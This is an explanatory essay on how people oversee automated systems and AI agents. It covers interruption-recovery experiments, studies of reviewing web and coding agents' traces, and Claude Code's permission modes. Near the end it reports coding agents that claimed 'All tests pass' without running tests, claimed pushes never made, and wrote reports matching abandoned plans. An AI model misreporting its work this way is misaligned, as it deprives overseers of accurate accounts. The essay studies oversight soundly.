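The machine also needs a safe way to stop, which depends on the task. A rover on firm ground can usually stand still until new instructions arrive. A robot arm gripping something can't go limp. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm in position while the operator waits, with a separate lock for the jaws. An agent halfway through changing a database may do more damage by stopping there than by finishing, so whoever delegates the task should also specify points where it can stop and leave the system usable.

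In the web shop case, the developer could have told the harness at 10:00 to stop the agent before it wrote to any shared file. At 2.5 actions a minute, holding every action for ten seconds would have added as much as 12 minutes to the half hour. Her rule would have stopped the agent once, at 10:04, before it changed the shared file. It would not have stopped a harmful action she hadn't thought to forbid.

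## Instant replay after an interruption in air-defence and drone control

Unlike a rover that can stand still after its drive while people on Earth work out what happened, aircraft keep moving while an air-defence operator catches up. If she turns away from her screen for two minutes, she returns to find that some have moved, changed course or appeared. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) tested one remedy, a button that replays the missed minutes at high speed, and found that it did more harm than good.

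### Five versions of the same display

The experiment had 35 participants, mostly members of the public and students. Each watched a simulated airspace resembling the Persian Gulf, with their own ship near the centre and about 50 aircraft on the screen at any time. They had to report significant changes in any aircraft that might be a threat, and ignore friendly aircraft and those flying along a marked air lane.

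A 15-minute scenario contained about 36 significant changes. In just over half, an inbound aircraft crossed one of three rings drawn 75, 50 and 25 miles from the ship, which was easy to infer. Another quarter were new aircraft appearing on the map. The rest were sudden descents, increases in speed, turns towards the ship, departures from an air lane and crossings from land to sea. To report a change, participants clicked on the aircraft and then on the attribute that had changed, so they had to know what had happened as well as where.

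The screen went blank without warning five times in each scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for 120 seconds, and the participant rated her workload until the map returned. One or two significant changes happened during each short interruption and five or six during each long one.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the display, or seven people per version if the groups were equal. In the version with no aid, participants had the live map and a panel of data on whichever aircraft they selected. An aircraft just inside a ring had probably just crossed it, but participants couldn't tell from its current altitude whether it had recently dived.

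Basic replay added a button that took the map back to the start of the last interruption and played it forward at 20 times normal speed until it reached the present. By the catch-up formula, that takes just over six seconds if the replay starts right after a two-minute interruption. Another version put a small red triangle on each aircraft at the moment it changed, with a popping sound, and removed the triangles when the replay ended. A fourth group had no replay, but the triangles appeared on the live map and stayed there until the participant reported the change.

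The last group used CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a table beside the map. For each significant change, software added a row with the time, the aircraft's number and a brief description. Selecting a row circled the aircraft on the map and brought up its data.

Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* gives approximate detection rates for most of the versions.

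| Version | How to find the aircraft | How to identify the change | Changes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Infer from the current map | Infer from the current map | 60% |
| Basic replay | Spot it in the replay | Spot it in the replay | 60% |
| Replay with markers | Red triangle during the replay | Spot it in the replay | Almost 80% |
| Markers alone | Red triangle on the live map | Infer from the current map | Few missed |
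| CHEX | Row in the table | Row in the table | 100% |

Participants with CHEX also responded 57% faster than those with no aid and made the fewest errors. Those with markers alone found most of the changed aircraft but made more errors than any other group, apparently because they were guessing what had changed.

### How replay made people slower

Averaged across all changes, response times with basic replay did not differ significantly from those with no aid. When St. John and colleagues separated the easy ring crossings from the other changes, basic replay was slower than every other version, including no aid. Participants who used it took 32 seconds to report a change that had happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds with no aid and 10 with CHEX. The clock stopped while the screen was blank, so these figures count only time when the participant could see the map.

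The extra time didn't help people with the replay find more changes either. They reported only half of the changes that happened during interruptions. People with no aid missed up to 48%, according to *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006), so they did about as well.

The nine-second difference may overstate the effect of the replay itself. Participants with basic replay were also slower on changes made while the live map was in view (22 seconds versus 17). With so few people in each group, some of this could be chance. Another explanation, from St. John and Smallman, is that watching a replay distracts the user from the live situation and so in effect lengthens the interruption.

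The number of replays makes this plausible. Participants pressed the basic button 31 to 34 times per scenario on average, for only five interruptions. Each press replayed everything since the start of the latest interruption, so replays got longer until the next interruption began. If an average press covered 90 seconds of activity, the replay lasted nearly five seconds, and 31 replays took about two and a half minutes. The screen was live for only nine and a half minutes of each scenario.

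Use of the button did not decline over the three scenarios, and participants whose replay had markers used it even more, 40 to 46 times. The researchers attribute this to "naive realism", a mistaken faith in displays that look like the real event. An earlier CHEX experiment supports the idea that people overestimate their ability to see changes. Participants with no aid correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence that they could do the task fell by 26% after they tried it.

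But participants in the 2005 experiment couldn't choose between replay and the CHEX table. Their persistence with replay shows that they preferred it to puzzling over the current map. It doesn't show that they would have kept using replay if CHEX had also been available.

### Change blindness

The researchers attribute the poor detection rates to change blindness, the failure to notice a visible change. A jump or flicker on a screen usually draws the eye. If a blank screen hides it, the viewer has to compare what she sees with what she remembers, and people remember much less of a scene than they think. In laboratory studies, people are slow to find even a prominent difference between two versions of a picture when a brief blank separates them. An operator returning after two minutes has a harder task, because she must also work out which of many similar symbols is the aircraft she remembers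 seeing elsewhere on the map.

People miss changes even while watching the screen. In the 2005 experiment, participants with no aid missed 30% of the significant changes during live monitoring. A replay ought to help after an interruption, since it shows the moment of change again, but participants would presumably have missed changes in a normal-speed replay too.

At 20 times normal speed, five or six changes go by in about six seconds while dozens of other aircraft move across the map. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, point out that irrelevant movement competes with the visual signal of an important change. The 2005 experiment tried only one speed and did not track participants' eyes, so it can't show how much of the failure came from change blindness and how much from playing the map too fast. At five times normal speed, a two-minute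 interruption would have taken 24 seconds to replay, and participants might have noticed more.

Vallières and colleagues also distinguish changes that a person never looks at from changes she looks at without noticing. A table helps with the first kind because the row is still there when she turns to it. But reading the table takes some of the attention she needs for the map, which can make her more likely to look at a change there without noticing it.

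In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (2021), 110 participants tracked five of twelve moving dots. Another task then hid the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while they kept moving. Participants with better working memory identified the targets more accurately after gaps of all three lengths. Those better at visual search resumed faster, but only after gaps of 15 or 30 seconds. After a longer gap, people seem to combine what they remember with a fresh search of the screen, so a replay helps with only part of resuming the task.

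### Who decides which changes matter

CHEX had an advantage that no real monitoring tool would have. The researchers had decided which changes were significant, and the software logged all of them in the table. A participant could get a perfect score by working down the rows. The experiment therefore shows that a table is a good way to present the right changes, but it doesn't show that software can identify them.

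Smallman and St. John acknowledge that they leave detection aside, but they suggest simple rules based on what operators say they care about, such as an alert when an aircraft drops below 10,000 feet. St. John and Smallman call such rules "trip wires" and note that automatic detection raises familiar problems of trust and reliability.

An imperfect detector can still beat an unaided person. A person who detects 60% of the 36 changes in a scenario misses about 14. If software found 80% of them and she reported only what it listed, she would miss about seven. By this simple count, the table helps as long as the software misses fewer changes than she would alone.

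But the count treats all missed changes as equally serious. A rule will tend to miss events that its writer didn't expect, and those may be the dangerous ones. An operator who relies on the table may also spend less time looking at the map, where she might have noticed them.

In a Dutch experiment, the software had a more limited role: it marked changes and left participants to decide whether they called for action. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018), in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, had 22 participants supervise a simulated system that holds a vessel in position at sea. They monitored nine readings, including wind strength, thruster power and wave height. When a reading changed by more than a set amount, an arrow appeared beside it and stayed there. Participants used rules they had learned to choose one of six responses, from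 "OK" to "Detach".

After an interruption of about two minutes, the arrows raised the share of correct responses from 58% to 78%, close to the 80% achieved with neither an interruption nor arrows. But participants were still slow. A correct response took 23.9 seconds with the arrows and 26.4 without them, compared with 14.6 seconds when there was no interruption. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that people returning to a task first have to remember what they were doing, and the arrows didn't help with that.

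This is better evidence that simple markers can help than the perfect scores with CHEX are, because the participants still had to judge what the changes meant. But the researchers had set the thresholds in advance, and it is much easier to write rules for nine readings than for everything that might happen in an airspace.

### Replay with bookmarks

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) suggested that the 2005 replay may have performed poorly because users could not choose which events to watch. They also said that it did not highlight any events. This is true of the basic replay but not of the version with red triangles, whose users still missed about a fifth of the changes.

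Their own experiment put participants in charge of four drones that had to reach targets and avoid threat areas. An extra screen showed a timeline with an icon, or bookmark, for each event, such as a new threat area or a drone changing its route. In one version of the tool, clicking a bookmark showed the map as it had been at that moment, with the relevant object highlighted. Another version also let participants replay any chosen stretch as an animation at about ten times normal speed. A control group had neither version. Everyone had a message log with critical events in red, so even the control group had a text record of events, unlike the no-aid group in the 2005 experiment.

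Nine students took part, or three per version if the groups were equal. Each left the room six times during a 35-minute session to spend about two minutes finding streets on an online map. On returning, they had to make a decision about the mission. Half of these decisions were simple, with only one action that would work. In the complex ones, several actions would work, but events during the absence made one of them best. For example, if a threat area on a drone's route had been drifting south, it was better to fly around the north side. The current map showed where the threat was but not which way it had been moving, so a replay should help here.

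Participants with either version of the tool reported 90% of the events that occurred while they were away, compared with 75% for the control group. Some of that advantage may have come from copying, because participants consulted the bookmarks while filling in their event reports. Recovery time did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.632).

The paper calls the improvement in accuracy for simple decisions significant at a threshold of 0.1, twice the usual 0.05, but the p-value it gives is 0.102, which narrowly misses that threshold. For complex decisions, where knowing the history should have helped most, the p-value was 0.816.

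The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Its most useful findings are about how people used the tool. When a decision was complex, they tended to recover faster with bookmarks alone than with the animation, probably because they could jump between events without watching the time in between. Several found the timeline cluttered. To make decisions, participants relied mainly on the bookmarks for threats and targets, which bore directly on the mission, and hardly used those for changes in the drones' status.

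Members of the same MIT laboratory then built a simpler timeline, without the animation, for a commander protecting a convoy with a team of drones. The summary of *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) reports that the timeline slowed recovery but improved decisions, especially in complex situations. However, the figures in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) show no significant overall difference in recovery time (p = 0.31) or accuracy (p = 0.24).

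Six of the twelve participants were students in a military officer-training programme. Officer trainees with the timeline took 25 seconds longer to recover than those without it, while for the other participants the difference was just over one second. The computer logs recorded only two people ever clicking on the timeline, but the researchers suspect that the slower participants were looking at it without touching it. The timeline was on a tablet, away from the large wall displays, and people found looking back and forth distracting.

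Most participants relied on their own methods. Five of the twelve compared the map with their memory of it. Six also noted the time they left so that they could look for newer messages when they returned. A display could easily mark this point for them by drawing a line across the message log when they leave.

### When the operator has other work to do

In the 2005 experiment, participants only had to find and report changes between interruptions. A real operator also has to decide which aircraft are dangerous and act against them. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, had 62 students do all of this in a simulated warship. The students classified up to ten aircraft at a time, estimated how soon the hostile ones would arrive and fired missiles at them. One group had a table of changes modelled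 on CHEX, another had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, and a third had no aid.

Both aids slowed people down. After a 24-second interruption, participants took 2.1 seconds to make their first click with no aid, 2.6 with the table and 3.0 with the timeline. Half a second may not matter much, but the groups with aids also tended to destroy hostile aircraft later, a difference that was statistically significant only for the timeline.

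Participants barely used either tool. In the first three seconds after an interruption, they spent about 4% of the time looking at the table or 6% at the timeline. They still moved their gaze between fewer parts of the screen than people with no aid did. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of another display added to the workload and narrowed participants' attention.

The experiment gave the table little chance to help. To isolate the effect of the interruption, the researchers made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during it or in the 20 seconds before and after, so a participant who checked the table on returning would have found no new hostile aircraft. The table also listed every change, important or not. The experiment is good evidence that an extra display has a drawback, but weaker evidence of how useful a well-filtered table would be after a serious change.

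Vallières and colleagues used the same simulation to test whether people noticed aircraft turning from harmless to threatening. When participants also had to classify aircraft and fire missiles, CHEX made them worse at detecting these changes and raised their perceived workload. In another experiment, the researchers removed the other tasks, and CHEX helped again. This largely reconciles the results. A table of changes seems to work well when people can give it their full attention, but badly when they have other tasks to do at the same time.

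### From aircraft to an agent's actions

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying their results to one is an inference. An agent's trace already records past events, whereas an air-defence map shows only the present unless somebody adds a history. But the reviewer still has to find the few entries in the trace that matter, so the trace is more like the unfiltered table that Hodgetts and colleagues tested than like CHEX.

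For the developer who returned to her web shop at 10:30, a closer equivalent of CHEX would be a list of lasting changes. Software could compare the files at 10:00 with those at 10:30, then add any messages the agent had sent and any permissions it had altered. Each row would link to the step in the trace where the agent made the change. The edit to the shared configuration file would appear in the list regardless of the agent's own comments about it. The list would hardly shorten the oversight latency, but it would make her less likely to miss the edit.

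Such a list would miss files that the agent changed and then restored, and data that it read and sent elsewhere, because comparing the files at two moments does not reveal them. Software also cannot tell whether an edit was acceptable unless somebody has specified what the task allows. The list is best suited to changes that are reversible, or too common to hold for approval each time.

Replay would still be useful for questions about order and cause. The developer might want to know whether the agent had read a warning about the shared file before editing it, much as the drone operator needed to know which way the threat area had been drifting. She could start from the row for that file and read the steps around it instead of replaying the whole half hour. Scott's participants tended to recover faster with bookmarks, which is weak evidence for this approach.

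Unlike an air-defence operator, she can also pause what she is monitoring and spend a few minutes only on finding the changes. CHEX worked under those conditions. If three other agents are still running and sending her questions, pausing this one does not create those conditions, and the list becomes one more display that divides her attention.

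## Checking a web agent's recorded steps in Magentic-UI

When an agent is sent to look something up, it visits web pages and returns with an answer but changes nothing, so a list of changed files does little to help the user decide whether to believe the answer. Magentic-UI, from Microsoft Research, is an interface for agents that operate a web browser and can also run code and handle files. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used it to study how well people check such agents' work, running three studies with 12 participants each.

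A Magentic-UI user types in a task, and the agent proposes a plan that she can edit. As the agent works, a column of text lists the plan steps and describes each action. If she collapses a step, a summary replaces its actions. A second panel shows the browser live, and she can take control of it at any point. Magentic-UI stores screenshots at regular intervals, and an icon beside an action opens the relevant one. When the agent finishes, it adds a summary with the final answer. She can run several tasks at once and switch between them with tabs.

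Magentic-UI requires the user to approve irreversible actions, such as payments, before the agent takes them. The user can watch all other actions live or review them later in the trace.

### A guessed ticket price

In the first study, participants started three tasks at the same time, so they had to leave runs alone and come back to them. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned to visit four times in a year.

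Twelve attempts at the aquarium task ran to completion, and ten produced a wrong answer. The most common fault was a missing youth price. In six attempts the agent couldn't find it, so it estimated one and carried on. The saving is

S = 4D − A

where D is the cost of one day's tickets for the family and A the cost of the passes. Suppose the agent guesses the five-year-old's daily ticket $5 too low. Then D is $5 too low and S is $20 too low. The formula and the arithmetic are both correct, and the result looks as plausible as the right one would.

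Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of those three found the correct answer. The aquarium's prices also varied by day, and the participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, highest or weekend price.

Another assumption was harder to see. Visitors have to tick a box on the aquarium's website to get the price for Washington residents. The agent didn't tick it, so the trace had no action to record. Only two participants realised that the agent had treated the family as non-residents, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

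The other tasks went better. One of nine pizza attempts failed, after the participant had added two side dishes to the order. The log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. Five of ten appetizer attempts were wrong, in most cases because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer recipes.

Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only if something in the result seemed unlikely. That check would catch an implausible saving of $5,000 but not a saving that is wrong by $20. Others noticed a problem and let it go, including one who saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official site and decided to trust it anyway. Most also found the trace wordy and repetitive. One said that after missing the moment it was "hard for me to go back". This is a serious drawback in a tool that people want to leave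 running, as eight of the twelve did, largely because the agent was slow.

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these failure rates don't show how often web agents go wrong in general. But they marked the answers leniently, and accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

### A sensible route to a wrong answer

For the second study, the researchers tried to replace the long trace with a better summary, and made three kinds by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display briefly described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with links to the evidence. The specification had a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests. All three linked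 to screenshots with the relevant passages highlighted, and the full trace remained available.

Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information to judge, and the researchers counted this as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
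|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The aquarium task shows why a flowchart can mislead. Its boxes might read "find ticket prices", "find pass prices", "multiply by four" and "subtract", which is how most people would plan the job. The agent guessed during the first step, but that box looks the same whether the agent read a price or made one up. Participants who accepted wrong answers had checked the plan and missed the mistake in how the agent carried it out. They often wrote that the steps seemed logical, or that they would have followed a similar process themselves.

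Screenshots could mislead in a similar way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because there was evidence for every criterion they could think of, and some didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same point.

The specification drew people's attention to the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made. It could also show that the agent had failed to find something, which one participant said the other two displays didn't show at all. But people struggled to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. This may partly explain why they took over two minutes longer with the specification.

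The percentages for each display come from only 23 judgements of wrong answers, of which participants got nine right with the flowchart and 15 with the specification. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. When Magentic-UI had captured a page before it loaded, or the agent had cited text without scrolling to it, the researchers took the missing screenshot themselves, so participants had evidence that someone reviewing the original run would not have had.

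### Quicker reviews and surer mistakes

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click an icon to see the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, with about five minutes per run. They used this interface for four runs and a copy of the ordinary one for the other four. Half the agent's answers in each set were wrong.

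When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The researchers express such differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For time, g was −0.65, a medium effect by the usual convention. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18). The largest effect was on the confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer, which rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85).

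The small gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48 per interface, and both came from accepting right answers rather than catching more errors. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two right answers with the old one and none with the new one. The new design helped people confirm good work and shortened the search for errors, but 11 wrong answers still got through, and the people who accepted them were more confident.

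The researchers suggest that the green ticks could have raised participants' confidence. They assigned the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy, such as a calculation, and miss an error elsewhere. In the aquarium task, the calculation would have been correct, so checking it would not have revealed the error.

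With so few participants, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on time includes zero, and the interval for the effect on confidence extends from about zero to 1.88. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before. In the third study they could browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a real difference in accuracy between the interfaces, since someone who redoes the task depends less on either one. Several said they wouldn't redo tasks in everyday use.

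The second and third studies also used only questions that the researchers could mark right or wrong, and only runs that had already finished, so the agent took no further actions during the review.

### Reading the plan while the agent clicks

Watching the agent live avoids the need to catch up but divides the reviewer's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to supervise Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on websites with "dark patterns". These are designs that push visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as pre-ticked boxes. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others. During supervision, one side of the screen showed the agent's plan in words and the other showed what it was doing on the page.

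Eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen had to infer why the agent had made a choice, and they weren't examining the website while they did so. One assumed the agent had picked the cheapest product.

Participants also looked mainly where the agent went. One said of the products Operator hadn't selected, "I did not even see other ones." Asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants answered "no" for 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone.

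Participants nevertheless got better results in many cases when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but its results table shows ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two tasks that went worse with supervision. Participants often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they hadn't recognised. Operator itself probably contributed to the better results, since the researchers had picked it because it avoided more dark patterns than the other agents they tested.

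Participants watched a recorded video of Operator. They could pause the video, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping ahead. A live agent would have kept going while they read unless it was asking for confirmation or they had stopped it, so people supervising a live run might miss even more.

In the warship experiments, operators had a similar problem when they had to watch both a map and a table of changes. With a recording, the reviewer can read the description of an action and then look at the matching screenshot, and neither changes while she does. She loses the chance to stop the action, but for a web search that she can repeat, the recording is usually worth that loss.

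### Three tools for longer runs

An agent run lasting several hours produces too much text to read from start to finish. Three research teams have tried using timelines and diagrams to make such runs easier to review.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that shows several agents at once as workers in a cartoon office. When the user opens an agent's desk, she sees a live feed that separates its reasoning from its tool calls, a timeline of how long each activity took, and a console with the commands it ran. She can interrupt the agent's current turn with a message, or save a whole session with its files and restore it later.

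To test the display, the researchers asked eight people questions about recorded runs, such as which files the agent had produced or what it had spent its time on. Participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. One score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for some of the accuracy gap. The study didn't test whether people could steer an agent better.

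AgentGUI can also have another language model audit the work and send the agent back to finish it. In a test with a simulated patient record, one audit raised the completion rate of a small agent model from 44% to 78%. But the scoring program only checked whether the required files were present, so a file full of errors would have counted as complete.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is for research projects that an agent carries out alone. It arranges the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with a recorded reason. The user can also arrange the papers, experiments and findings in a table, a timeline or several other views, and follow a link from any item to the turn that produced it.

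Fourteen researchers used Atlas to review finished runs on their own questions. The runs had lasted 84 minutes on average. Each researcher also reviewed another run in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer. They rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions on a seven-point scale, and the median was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat. The chat log also contained the directions that the agent had put off or ruled out, but participants had trouble finding them there. Suh and colleagues measured only what participants felt they understood. In the Magentic-UI results, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy, so these ratings are weak evidence that people would catch more mistakes with Atlas.

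A tree of research directions can also leave out important details. One researcher the team interviewed before building Atlas had found by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. A tree could place that experiment on the correct branch without showing the sample size.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace for coding agents in *From Watching to Steering*. It draws each action as a node in a graph that grows as the agent works. Actions that took longer have larger nodes, and failed actions are red. Clicking a node opens the matching part of the conversation and the execution record.

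The user can start a new branch from any earlier action. One participant in the study had asked for a web app that suggests meals, and the agent chose a visual style without consulting him. He went back to just before the agent began to build and told it to settle the design with him first. The new branch kept the completed discussion of features, and the old branch stayed visible in grey. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study had asked to be able to return to a faulty step, change something and continue from there.

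Such a branch is a re-run from a chosen step and doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the project on the abandoned branch.

| Tool | What it shows | How the researchers tested it | Return to an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | Live feed, timeline and console for several agents | 8 people answered questions about recorded runs | The user can redirect the current turn or restore a saved session |
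| Atlas | Tree of directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out | 14 researchers reviewed finished runs and rated the tool; 6 used it for a week | The user can inspect old branches; reopening them is future work |
| VibeTrace | Graph of individual actions, with failures in red | 20 people answered questions about recorded runs; 8 used it on live tasks | The user can branch from any earlier action |

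In the test of VibeTrace's display, participants answered 95% of questions correctly in 44 seconds on average. With the same coding agent's plain terminal output, they got 76% right and took 100 seconds. These figures look much better than those from Magentic-UI, but the task was easier. Participants who are asked "what caused this error?" already know that there is an error. In the AgentGUI test, they even got guidance on where to find the relevant information. The Magentic-UI participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, as a reviewer usually does. The diagrams probably help people find something once they know what they are looking for, much as a table of changes helped air-defence operators when somebody had already chosen the right changes.

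There is less evidence on branching. The eight people who used VibeTrace on live tasks liked being able to intervene, but the researchers didn't measure whether their branches turned out better. In a separate benchmark test, the researchers replaced the user with a program that already knew whether the agent's solution was correct, so the test can't show how well a person would recognise the step where a run went wrong.

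### What agents write about their own work

All these interfaces combine tool calls logged by the harness with a plan, comments and a final summary written by the agent itself. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers and designers, who questioned the reliability of such summaries and preferred a record based on observable actions. During the week-long trial of Atlas, one researcher concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the trajectory showed that the agent had never retrieved the intended dataset.

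In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared what coding agents wrote with what the agents did in 5,851 sessions from the SWE-chat collection. For each session, the researchers looked for a stated plan, the log of tool calls and the agent's last message to the developer, which they treated as its report.

On average, a report covered 9.4% of the logged actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. Its reconstructions scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. If the web shop's agent made 75 tool calls in half an hour, a report of average coverage would account for about seven of them and could easily leave out the edit to the shared configuration file.

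A report with low coverage can still be useful, because readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened. It matters more whether reports include the few actions with lasting effects, which the study didn't measure because it counted all actions alike. Its results do suggest that a brief report is a weak warning sign, since coverage was only 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

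Agents also abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had planned. There is nothing wrong with that, since a plan often needs to change once the agent has read the code. But a reader could be misled if the agent then described the work as though it had followed the plan. To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the steps in the plan P, the log L and the report R into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how far the agent had departed from its plan:

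Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, and |P| is the number of steps in the plan. They compared the report with the plan and the log in a similar way:

Repair = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)]/|R|

A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads the file and edits it twice. It reports completing all three planned steps. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so the divergence is 1/3. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the repair value is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3.

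The median repair value across all sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally lean towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence (the rank correlation was 0.55), and where agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work. Part of this relationship comes from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and repair can't be positive. We should therefore expect some increase as divergence rises from zero, whatever the agent writes. The correlation probably overstates the tendency, but the finding is still a reason to compare reports with logs most carefully after a change of plan.

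One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The researchers checked 99 claims against the logs and found support for 36. They had chosen the claims to cover different kinds of verdict, so the result isn't an estimate of how often agents make unsupported claims.

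A language model checked the same 99 claims and accepted 66. Its verdicts matched the human reading so poorly that the researchers drew no conclusions from them. Anyone who plans to have a second model check an agent's report should first test how lenient that model is.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces treat claims about actions differently from claims about results. Software can link "I edited the configuration file" to the edit. To support "all tests pass", it needs to find the command that ran the tests, and it could flag the claim if it finds none. The developer who returns to her web shop can check for that command herself by searching the log. If the last test run came before the last edit, the agent hasn't tested the code she is about to accept.

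## Approving, watching and interrupting Claude Code

The developer can search the log only for work the agent has already done. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally let her object earlier by waiting for her approval before almost every command or file change. Many users stopped reading these requests or switched them off. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been handing most approvals to a second AI model, so people now oversee the agent mostly by interrupting it or reviewing its work afterwards.

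### The permission prompt

A permission prompt shows the user an action the agent proposes, such as a shell command, and the action runs only if she approves it. The permission mode determines how many actions need this approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands |
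| Plan | Read files and run commands that the classifier approves, but not edit code until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to automatic safety checks |
| Don't ask | Use only the tools the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no safety checks |

Manual mode produces many approval prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of them and warned of the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues also describe. By August, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

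If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a user who reads every one will still approve 97, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. People's settings are better evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share who allowed every shell command at 5%. Another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program, which has much the same effect because a Python program can run shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. So without an automatic check, many users would realistically have had no check.

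### From approving to interrupting

Users also change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Auto mode did not exist yet, so no classifier checked the actions in the user's place.

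Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. A new user approves each action in advance and seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore takes the interruptions to indicate "some form of active monitoring".

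That is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before. In Manual mode, a user can refuse a command at the prompt. Once she approves everything automatically, she can stop a command only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings pushed new users towards approving each action.

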